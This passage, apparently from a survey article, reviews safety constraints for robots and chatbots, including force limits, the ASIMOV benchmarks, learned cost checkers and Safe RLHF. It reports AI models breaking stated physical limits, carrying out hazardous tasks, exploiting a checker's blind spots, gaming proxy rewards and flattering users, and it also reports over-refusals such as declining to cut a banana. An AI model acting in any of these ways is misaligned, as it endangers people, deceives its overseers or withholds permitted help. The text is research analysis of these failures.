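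The 50 N threshold for Class I robots also separates machines that need more safeguards from those that need fewer. But engineers can trace it to experiments in which people pressed a button when a plunger began to hurt, and a robot below the threshold can't exert more than 50 N. No comparable experiment links 10²⁵ operations to an amount of harm. A cost constraint on training compute would keep a model small without limiting how much it harms people.

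### Safety as a property of the whole system

Some safety engineers think that looking for the right numerical limit is the wrong way to start. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. Leveson's examples include NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, whose sensors and software worked as designed. The probable cause was that the jolt of its legs unfolding triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground, so the software registered a landing and switched off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

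Roel Dobbe applies this view to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe argues that technical choices about a model or algorithm can't alone make an AI system safe, and that designers also have to analyse where people will use the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. For a sales agent that manipulates customers, designers would ask who profits from each sale, whether customers can cancel, who reads their complaints and who has the authority to switch the agent off. A company can change all of these without measuring manipulation.

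The robot standards partly reflect this view. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application, meaning the robot together with its tools, workpieces and task, can be shown to be safe for working with people. In ISO's example, a robot that handles a small hot bolt is more dangerous than one that handles a large box of paper tissues. ISO also states that no list could include every significant hazard. Zanella and colleagues warn that companies may neglect safeguards if they believe a robot is safe by design.

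An organisation has to maintain even a simple force limit. Brakes wear out, and a new program can send the arm along a different path, so DGUV calls for yearly inspections and for new measurements after such changes. The 2025 edition also requires protection against network intruders, who could switch off a safety function.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose numerical conditions for authorising a particular robot to do a particular kind of task at a particular site. In one example, the robot must first complete 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in total. They acknowledge that no experiments support these values, and the count would include only problems that a supervisor noticed. Eide and Holt work for a company that is developing its own certification scheme.

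Limits on components are still useful in the system view. Leveson's own method derives constraints for each part from the hazards of the whole system, and a force limit, such as 140 N for a trapped hand, is one such constraint. It protects a worker's hand whether a programming error, a badly trained policy or a careless colleague causes the accident, because the injury comes from the same contact in every case. Even an organisation with an excellent safety culture needs to know this limit.

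A limit gives that protection only if it operates independently of the agent's judgement. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) wrote physical limits, such as a maximum payload, into models' instructions, and the models broke them in 38.6 to 75 per cent of test cases.

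## Physical dangers that no instrument reports

A robot can stay within every force and pressure limit in the ISO standards and still put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to an allergic guest. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic safety as meeting the common-sense constraints that rule out such actions. There are too many of these constraints to list, but others require a robot to carry a wine glass upright and never to point a knife at anyone.

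Any one of these constraints is fairly easy to enforce once somebody has thought of it. An engineer could limit the tilt of a wine glass to ten degrees, and the robot's joint sensors could measure the angle. But the robot would also need to detect that it was holding a glass, that the glass contained wine, and that it was serving the wine rather than pouring it down the sink.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a robot told to grasp a chainsaw and cut the leg off a table. The instruction may be reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table, yet force, speed and temperature readings could be identical in both cases. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can at least try to tell the two situations apart. The researchers built a set of tests called ASIMOV to measure how well these models do so.

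### A test built from hospital reports

Part of ASIMOV comes from a database of injuries treated in about 100 US hospital emergency departments. Each entry briefly describes an injury, such as a man stepping on a nail or a woman cutting her finger while cleaning kitchen tongs. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model used 338,265 cases from 2023 to write short scenes, each with safe and unsafe actions. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and classes are about to change. The custodian can put out "wet floor" signs or leave without doing so.

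Researchers can't safely stage accidents to photograph them, so Sermanet and colleagues edited ordinary pictures instead:

1. They took a frame from a video of a robot or a person doing an everyday task.
2. Gemini proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table.
3. An image generator added it to the picture.
4. Gemini described several situations that the new picture might show. For each one it wrote harmless and harmful instructions, and rules that would prevent the harmful ones.

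A model could often answer the resulting questions from the text alone, so the researchers also collected 59 images by hand for questions that can't be answered without the picture. For example, "place finger under this" may be harmless or very dangerous, depending on what "this" is.

ASIMOV contains nearly three million actions and instructions, but only 1,140 have human labels. Gemini generated most of the questions and rules, and was also tested on them. If Gemini consistently misses a kind of danger, that danger is probably absent from the questions, the rules and Gemini's answers. The hospital reports reduce this problem because they describe real injuries. But those injuries happened to people in everyday life, so they are a poor guide to accidents that only a robot would cause.

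### Written rules for robots

Sermanet and colleagues also used Gemini's rules to build "constitutions", which are lists in ordinary language that a model receives with each request. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. A program built each list by going through thousands of rules and adding a rule only if it was new and did not conflict ethically with those already there.

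Another program amended the rules by repeatedly asking a language model to invent a situation in which following a rule would turn out badly, then to write an amendment that dealt with it. For example, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being. A robot that took this literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

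In the test, the model saw a scene and an instruction and judged whether the instruction broke the rules. Its score was the share of cases in which it agreed with people's judgments. In one of the test's two modes, the adversary mode, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to obey its rules. This mode shows how much of the guidance comes from the rules themselves, because reversing the model's values changes the meaning of a rule to be good but not of a rule against leaving a fenced area.

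| Rules | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| Same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average was 84.3 per cent. In normal mode, though, those rules raised agreement by only about four percentage points over having no rules. Even that comparison favours the rules, because a model without them had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was undesirable.

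Amending the 32 generated rules raised their average from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, and most of the gain came in adversary mode. But amending Asimov's laws made them worse in both modes. Sermanet and colleagues found that amended rules tend to become very general, which may leave more to the model's own judgement.

The best set of rules also runs to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Processing it before each decision would slow a robot down. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review any such rules before use, but few people would read a set this long carefully. A set of 32 rules, less than a twentieth as long, scored 82.3 per cent.

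In a live demonstration over a video call, the model let a user cut a banana with a knife but objected when a hand lay on the cutting board instead, citing a rule against harming living things. Another time, it refused to let the user cut a banana because a different rule protected fragile items. It also refused to let someone cut an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues count the banana refusal as a failure of common sense, but not the egg refusal, since people disagree about that case.

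### Reading about a danger and seeing one

The second version of the test, ASIMOV-2.0, appeared in September 2025. Jindal and colleagues built it from 319 written injury scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 generated images, each with a physical constraint. Five people judged each scenario and video, and the researchers discarded cases on which the judges disagreed too much. The test therefore leaves out dangers that people can't agree about, such as the egg.

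In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury and its severity, then judge how an action, such as telling the grandmother at once, would change the risk.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the leading models of the time, correctly named the most likely injury in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. They were worse at judging actions. The top models were right 74 per cent of the time about how an action would affect the risk, and 66 per cent of the time about how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. A robot depends mostly on judging actions, because it has to choose what to do.

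Recognising danger was also harder in video than in text. Accuracy was 27 per cent lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and within half a second of the human judgement in 56 per cent of videos. Acting too early may cause only an unnecessary interruption, but a robot that acts even slightly too late can't prevent the injury.

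### A weight limit without a scale

The constraints tested with the 164 images look much more like ordinary cost constraints. In one example, a robot is told in its instructions that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, that it must use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms, and that it cannot lift anything heavier. A user asks it to point to the items in a picture that meet these limits.

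A designer could write the cost function in one line, returning 1 if the robot lifts more than 20 kilograms and 0 otherwise. The robot's hardware sets the limit, and nobody disputes it. But the robot has no reading of the weight before it lifts, so it has to estimate it from the picture and from how heavy iron, cardboard and cushions usually are. A closed box might contain either pillows or books. Once the robot starts to lift, the torque in its joints will show the weight, but by then an overloaded robot may already be tipping over.

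The same 20-kilogram limit would be easy to enforce in a warehouse where a database holds the weight of every parcel. So whether a load is a measurable hazard depends on where the robot works as well as on the limit. Without such a database, the robot could allow a margin for error, as the agent that controlled the chiller plants did. If objects can weigh up to 30 per cent more than the model estimates, the robot should leave anything it estimates at more than about 15.4 kilograms, since 15.4 × 1.3 is about 20. This works only if someone has measured how large the errors in the estimates can be.

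In this test, where violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent, the models had the most trouble with constraints involving the robot's gripper. In one case, the robot had a simple clamp and could not lift an object whose off-centre weight would make it rotate out of the grip. All the major models chose an unsafe place to hold the object.

Some violations had little to do with failing to recognise danger. In one case, a robot with sensitive sensors in its gripper was not to touch anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope with a glowing, smoking section. The model correctly identified the hot section but misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule, so it pointed to that section.

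Letting models reason for longer before answering generally reduced violations, especially for smaller models. The GPT models, however, did not improve consistently between medium and high reasoning effort. Small models matter here because they are fast enough to run on the robot itself, but longer reasoning slows them down.

Jindal and colleagues then gave further training to the reasoning model from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), an earlier Google DeepMind system for robots. From only 200 pairs of images and constraints, the model learned to list every object in the picture, mark each as permitted or forbidden, and point only at the permitted ones. They followed this with reinforcement learning that penalized the model whenever it pointed at a forbidden object.

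The trained model broke fewer constraints than any of the major models, and its reasoning was half as long. Its general accuracy at pointing did not change significantly. Accuracy matters because the violation rate counts only pointing at forbidden objects, so a model that never pointed at anything would score perfectly.

That penalty works as a cost signal for a danger that no instrument reports, but it depends on human labels. Human raters drew a box around each forbidden object, and the training program checked whether the model's point fell inside one. The heavy objects in a customer's garage will not have these labels.

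### Gemini Robotics 2 and ASIMOV-Agentic

Such models have since begun to direct robots. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. One of its models turns images and instructions into movements. Another, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task and calls the first model or other software to carry out each step.

The company introduced a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, for this planning role. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, correctly predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking for help would solve much of the payload problem, because a model that can't tell whether a box weighs 15 kilograms or 25 can ask its owner instead of guessing.

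The new planner can also make more use of existing instruments. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google tested it on ten types of instrument, including digital displays and liquid thermometers. A robot that can read a bathroom scale can weigh the box before carrying it, provided it can get the box onto the scale safely.

Hansen and Xu report significant gains over the previous version in following safety instructions and in detecting nearby people. The planner halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed only when the area was clear. But a person's distance is a measurable hazard, and a laser scanner wired to the brakes could stop the robot without relying on a model's judgement. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's document on the model's intended uses and limits, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical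 work.

Eide and Holt regard ASIMOV-Agentic as necessary but not sufficient. It tests the model, so it can miss faulty sensors, imprecise motors and problems that develop over a long shift. They also point out that safe behaviour can depend on who has authority. If a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin, the robot should decline and call a nurse, even if it can fetch the insulin.

A model that recognises a danger may also go ahead anyway. In September 2026, a group called Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test that gave three AI models control of real robot arms and five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 along with ASIMOV-Jailbreak,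 which tests whether a robot's model resists attempts to talk it out of its safety rules (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026).

### A model in place of a sensor

If a model can recognise semantic dangers, it could in principle supply the cost signal that no instrument provides. Developers of language models already do something similar when they train one model to score the harmfulness of another's text. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists CORE, a system that identifies safety regions in camera images and filters a robot's control commands to match. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a learned model during training to estimate whether the robot can still continue safely from its present state. If it can, the robot trains purely for reward, and near danger it trains to recover.

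The accuracy such a checker needs depends partly on how rare the dangers are. Suppose a household robot takes 1,000 actions a day, one of which would be dangerous. A checker that misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones will let through one dangerous action every ten days. It will also raise about 100 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. If each alarm stops the robot until someone responds, the owner will soon switch the checker off. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about one false alarm a day, which most owners could tolerate.

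The main measure in the original ASIMOV is agreement with human judgments, which combines misses and false alarms in a single figure. The best rules in the table still led to disagreement in about 12 per cent of cases in normal mode. Everyday actions are probably easier to judge than test questions, but the false-alarm rate would have to be about a hundred times lower. *LEASH* (2026) found that some models become overly cautious when people are near a physical robot but proceed smoothly in similar simulated scenes. A false-alarm rate measured in simulation may therefore be lower than the rate on a physical robot.

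The acceptable number of misses depends on what the checker replaces. Compared with no check, catching nine dangerous actions out of ten is a large improvement. But Jindal and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually meet standards such as IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by reliability. For a function in frequent use, its lowest grade allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If the household robot works ten hours a day and attempts one dangerous action each day, it would attempt 10,000 in that time, and the checker could miss at most about one of them. In ASIMOV-2.0, the leading models made a mistake about one time in nine when judging whether a written risk was highly severe.

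Small tests can't establish such low rates. Sermanet and colleagues had a second model check seven unsafe commands that an earlier study had obtained by tricking a self-driving vehicle's model. With the right instructions, the checker caught all seven. But a checker that misses a third of such commands would still have about a 6 per cent chance of catching all seven, and one that rejected every command would have scored just as well.

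Using the checker's output as a cost in training is more demanding still. Let C be the average number of actions that the checker flags per day, H the number that are really dangerous, and m the largest share of dangerous actions that it misses under any policy the robot could learn. The checker flags at least (1 − m)H actions, so

$$H\le \frac{C}{1-m}.$$

This is the kind of ceiling on harm that makes a cost constraint work. With m = 0.1 and a limit of one flagged action a day, the robot can take at most 1.1 dangerous actions a day on average. But if the checker also raises 100 false alarms a day during normal work, this limit would stop the robot from doing its job. Raising the limit to 100 lets it work, but then the formula guarantees only that it will take no more than 111 dangerous actions a day. The robot could learn to avoid false alarms, perhaps by never cutting bananas, and use the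 allowance for dangerous shortcuts.

The value of m also has to hold for whatever the robot learns to do, and a test with fixed questions can't establish that. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of danger, and the checker always catches nine and never catches the tenth. It will score 90 per cent on a test that covers them equally. But a robot that trains against it will shift to the tenth kind wherever that saves time, like the agent with two tactics, and the checker will then miss nearly all the remaining dangerous actions. If the checker's misses were scattered at random, the robot could not learn to exploit them, and the miss rate would stay at roughly 10 per cent.

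A robot has less opportunity to learn a checker's blind spots if the checker only blocks actions while the robot works and is not used in training. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate, protected "safety brain" along these lines, which would examine each command before it reached the robot's body. They did not build the complete system, and they note that it could work only if it received trustworthy camera images.

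## Language models trained against a learned cost

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned harmfulness score under a limit. Their method is the most direct attempt to extend cost constraints to harms that no sensor detects.

They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to fit a chatbot to people's preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the chatbot is trained to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In ordinary RLHF, a single preference has to cover both helpfulness and safety, so raters must trade one off against the other when they conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a complete and well-organised answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer.

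### From human labels to a cost

Safe RLHF separates the two judgments:

1. Workers label each reply as safe or harmful. A reply counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. The workers rank pairs of replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels.
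4. The chatbot trains to maximise its reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times its cost.

Separating the questions raised agreement between workers to 69 per cent on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, from 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. Workers choosing at random would agree about half the time, so even the separate judgments were fairly noisy.

The cost model gives each reply a score C. The difference between two scores predicts how people will rank the replies:

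$$P(A\text{ more harmful than }B)=\sigma(C_A-C_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores two points more than B, the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that a person will rank A as more harmful. Rankings alone can't show where harm begins, so the labels fix the zero point. The model treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary reply on the border between safe and harmful, whose score is 0. For a pair in which reply w is more harmful than reply l, training minimises

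$$-\log\sigma(C_w-C_l)-\log\sigma(s_wC_w)-\log\sigma(s_lC_l),$$

where s is +1 for a reply with a harmful label and −1 for one with a safe label.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of 0 or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. This change matters more for a chatbot than for the simulated robots, because safe replies have negative costs, which can cancel the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine replies with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 18 have an average of 0. A robot's cost is never negative, so a safe step can't cancel an unsafe one.

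The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and applied the whole procedure three times. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still drew harmful replies and added these to the training set. On separate test prompts, workers labelled 53.08 per cent of the original chatbot's replies as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final version's. People also preferred the final version's replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, by margins that correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons respectively.

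They also tried seven fixed penalties, with weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and moderate ones improved the chatbot less than the adjustable multiplier did.

These results show that a multiplier can enforce a learned cost. They are weaker evidence that the cost captured harm in general, because similar workers, using similar standards, produced both the final labels and the labels that trained the cost model. Both sets of labels would miss any harm that the workers couldn't recognise. The cost model also made mistakes about harms that the workers could recognise. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 86 per cent of test replies as safe or harmful.

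Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the released cost model to train a language model with only 70 million parameters.

### Can a safe reply get an unsafe score?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A prompt with k replies has k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so five replies give ten comparisons and five labels. Suppose reply A is very safe and scores −0.9, while reply B is safe but slightly worse. Each comparison with A pushes B's score up, and each safe label pushes it down. Pandit and colleagues calculate that, for five replies, B's optimal score is about 0.1. The cost model would treat B as unsafe, although workers had labelled it safe.

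This count does not match the formula that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both replies' labels with every comparison. Ten comparisons therefore bring 20 label terms, and the ratio stays the same however many replies there are. For one comparison between A and B, the part of the formula that depends on B's score is

$$-\log\sigma(C_B+0.9)-\log\sigma(-C_B),$$

which is smallest at −0.45, halfway between A's score and the border. Comparisons with other safe replies can pull B towards the border but not across it, as long as those replies have negative scores themselves. A real cost model can still misjudge B, since its training labels are noisy and a neural network can't give every reply its ideal score. But the imbalance of ten to five doesn't explain such errors.

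Pandit and colleagues have more direct evidence for another objection, that the cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The reply says that this is impossible without a lockpick, and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. The Safe RLHF cost model scores this harmless reply at 0.80, which it counts as unsafe, while the cost model of Pandit and colleagues gives it 0.05. The old model also scores a refusal to help someone steal government data as unsafe, perhaps because the refusal contains the words "dangerous" and "unethical". (The two scales differ, so the verdicts are easier to compare than the numbers. Zero is the border on the old scale, while the new one runs from 0 to 1.)

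A chatbot trained against a keyword detector can lower its cost by avoiding certain words. The training then does little to discourage harmful answers in bland language, and it somewhat discourages useful answers that mention poison or hacking.

### A classifier with a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier. They trained it on 2,500 prompts and replies labeled safe or unsafe, without using comparisons. The examples included harmless replies with alarming words, such as a lesson on ethical hacking, and harmful replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Any information that could help a criminal counted as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose.

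They had two chatbots, one trained with Safe RLHF and one with their own method, each reply to 1,000 prompts, and tested both cost models on the replies. Human experts then checked the replies that each cost model had classified as safe.

| Chatbot | Cost model | Passed as safe | Confirmed by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
| Safe RLHF | Old | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
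| New method | New | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |
| New method | Old | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |

Pandit and colleagues report that their new cost model matches human judgments about 92 per cent of the time. In this table, 92 per cent is the share of replies passed by the model that the experts confirmed as safe, and the old model's share is slightly higher. The new model's advantage is that it passes many more safe replies. Of at least 714 safe replies from the Safe RLHF chatbot, the old model passed only 86. Such excessive caution makes a chatbot less useful but doesn't let more harm through. The new model passed 72 harmful replies from that chatbot, compared with eight for the old model.

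XSTest, an independent set of 450 prompts, mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. On a scale where 1 is best, the new cost model scored 0.91 and 0.96 on the two chatbots' replies, close to the human experts' 0.89 and 0.92. The old model scored 0.07 and 0.32, which supports the keyword objection.

The new chatbot was also a clear improvement over the Safe RLHF chatbot when people compared the two on 1,172 prompts. They found the new one less harmful in 677 cases and the old one in 455, with 40 ties. The improvement looked much larger on 120 unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, where the new cost model classified 106 of the new chatbot's replies as safe, compared with 22 of the old one's. But that test favoured the new chatbot, which had been trained against the same cost model.

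Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, but this reduced harm much less than their combination of rankings and labels. Pandit and colleagues may have succeeded because of better examples or a different penalty. They changed both at once and plan to test them separately.

Their penalty has a fixed weight λ and applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. The chatbot maximises

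$$R(\pi)-\lambda\max\big(C(\pi)-d,\,0\big),$$

where R is its average reward, C is its average cost and d is the limit. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and some maximum M. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε then loses more than λε. If λ is at least M/ε, the loss is larger than any possible reward, so the policy's total is negative. Any policy within the limit has a total of at least zero, so the best policy can't exceed the limit by more than ε. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a weight of 100 is enough.

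In practice, large weights make the chatbot less useful. At a weight of 30, the cost model rated every reply as safe, but many replies were much less helpful. The researchers therefore chose a moderate weight by experiment. They didn't calculate the maximum reward, so the theorem doesn't necessarily apply to the chatbot they trained.

Even where the theorem applies, it limits the classifier's average score, not the harm that people suffer. Pandit and colleagues say that they enforce safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". The new scores remove one weakness of Safe RLHF. They can't be negative, so safe replies can't cancel out harmful ones, and an average of 0.05 means that at most one reply in ten scores 0.5 or more. But the proof would also hold for a classifier trained on random labels. When the classifier passed replies from its own chatbot, experts judged about 6 per cent of them unsafe.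 If further training made such replies more common, the average score might not rise.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a guarantee for single replies. The chatbot writes ten candidates, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after a penalty for excess cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty is large enough, the chosen reply will exceed the limit by at most ε. Because this guarantee applies to each reply, good replies can't offset a bad one in an average, but it depends on the same scores.

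### Stopping while the proxy still works

Training can also make a learned reward less reliable, because the chatbot may learn to give replies that score well without being good. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used constraints to stop training from pushing a reward past the point where it is reliable.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a person's actual reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, the researchers used an average of several other measures of text quality. When they trained the model on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell, and they called the turning point a "proxy point".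 Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

In the most successful version, the model stayed as close as possible to its original behaviour while bringing both rewards to their proxy points and keeping them there. The multipliers could become negative, so exceeding a proxy point lowered the model's score. This version scored better on the evaluation than ordinary training with tuned fixed weights, and it remained stable when the researchers trained it for three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent below the proxy points made the evaluation score level off too early, while setting them 10 per cent above let the model optimise the rewards past the point where they were useful.

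To find the turning point, someone has to measure the quality that the reward is supposed to represent. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest pausing training occasionally to collect human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward based on a language model and used a separate "gold" model to find the turning point.

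Human ratings will show the turning point only if people notice that the replies are getting worse. If users enjoy flattery, as OpenAI found with a ChatGPT update in 2025, their ratings may keep rising as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic, leaving no peak at which to stop.

### Chance, rare failures and unsafe training

A chatbot can also meet its cost limit by luck, because researchers estimate the average from a sample of prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, addressed this problem with a separate test after training. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

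$$\text{upper bound}=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where C̄ is the average over n test prompts, s is the standard deviation and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound exceeds the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a chatbot.

Suppose the limit is 0, the measured average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 2. At 90 per cent confidence, t is about 1.28. With 400 prompts the upper bound is 0.08, so the chatbot fails, although its measured average is within the limit. With 4,000 prompts the bound is −0.01 and it passes. The chatbot is trained under a stricter limit than the one in the test to make it more likely to pass.

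In 30 trials with a small model, the procedure never returned a chatbot whose average cost exceeded the limit. This is just enough trials to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, the researchers' target. The guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but jailbreakers try to send different ones. Adding test prompts reduces random error but doesn't correct a cost model that misjudges a certain kind of reply.

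A chatbot can also meet a limit on average cost while still giving rare but very harmful replies, the problem Tetteh and Fleming described for other agents. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the new chatbot's whole range of costs with the original's. If 100 replies from each chatbot were sorted by cost, the new chatbot's highest cost would ideally be no higher than the original's highest, its second-highest no higher than the original's second-highest, and so on.

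The constraint used in training is looser. It requires the improvements to add up to a certain total, but does not subtract the places where the new chatbot is worse. It therefore guarantees a lower overall risk only if those places disappear, which the researchers report usually happens by the end of training. They can also give more weight to the worst replies.

The cost model classified 55 per cent of the original chatbot's replies as safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 97 per cent for a modified version that concentrated on the most harmful replies. An independent test, in which GPT-4o-mini compared replies to the hostile prompts in HarmBench, gave a less clear result. These prompts were not used in training. The modified version won 28.6 per cent of its comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 24.9 per cent and tied the rest. The gap between wins and losses is smaller than the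 variation between training runs.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that lets one model switch between degrees of caution after training, so a medical service could use a stricter setting than a general assistant. The paper leaves open how to choose the setting, and calls reward and cost models "imperfect proxies for human judgments".

Other work addresses gaps in the training process:

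- **The final model.** Standard guarantees often apply to an average over all the versions produced during training, but a company releases only the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) changes the updates to reduce swings and make the last version reliable.
- **Harm during training.** *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version, including experimental ones, to meet the limits with high probability. This matters if the people giving feedback are real users.
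- **Several harms at once.** *MultiRisk* (2025) sets score thresholds so that a system stays within several separate risk budgets, and demonstrates this with three.
- **Models that can't be retrained.** *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as it writes.

None of these methods corrects a cost model that gives manipulative replies a low score.

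### Constraints learned from examples

Designers can try to infer the constraints from examples of safe behaviour instead of asking people to judge replies. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for simulated driving in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Drivers have different destinations and preferences, but all keep a safe distance from other cars. The algorithm records each driver's average on a set of chosen features and treats any mixture of those averages as safe.

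Suppose one safe driver averages 90 kilometres per hour with a gap of 60 metres to the car ahead, and another averages 50 with a gap of 20. The algorithm allows a policy that averages 70 with a gap of 40, because it is halfway between them. It rejects a policy that averages 90 with a gap of 20, because no mixture of the two drivers has those averages. Lindner and colleagues prove that every allowed policy is safe if the true costs are weighted sums of the features, and that allowing any other policy would require further assumptions.

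Applying this to manipulation would require conversations known to be safe and features that distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation. If the features cover politeness and factual accuracy but not what the listener comes to believe, a misleading conversation could have the same average feature values as an honest one.

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, also use bad examples, such as a wrong answer that ends with an insult. Their method learns a reward and a set of costs by contrasting these with good examples. They tested it in a small text-based navigation task, where the agent broke fewer constraints after the danger zones moved. Those zones have definite locations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could learn a constraint on manipulation.

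### What a judge can see in one reply

People can recognise an insult or bomb-making instructions as harmful by reading the reply. A cost model can learn from their labels and score a new reply before the user receives it. The model will make mistakes, and jailbreakers will look for them, but experts can find them too by reading more replies. The fall from 53 to 2.45 per cent in Safe RLHF came from judgments of this kind. Dai and colleagues worked only with single exchanges and named longer conversations as a possible extension.

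Other harms build up over many replies. Suppose a companion chatbot sends a lonely user one reply every evening, and each reply makes staying at home sound slightly more attractive than seeing friends. A judge who reads one of these replies will probably label it safe. If the cost model scores each reply −1, a year of them adds up to −365, so the relationship seems safer the longer it lasts. If the scores are between 0 and 1 instead, the total rises with every reply, so even a healthy friendship seems to grow more harmful over time.

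*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a user's interaction with a model as a CMDP with no fixed end, and learns from human preferences without fitting a reward model. This formulation can represent harm that builds up over time. But people would still have to judge long stretches of interaction, and few could read a year of someone's conversations and tell whether the chatbot had isolated them.

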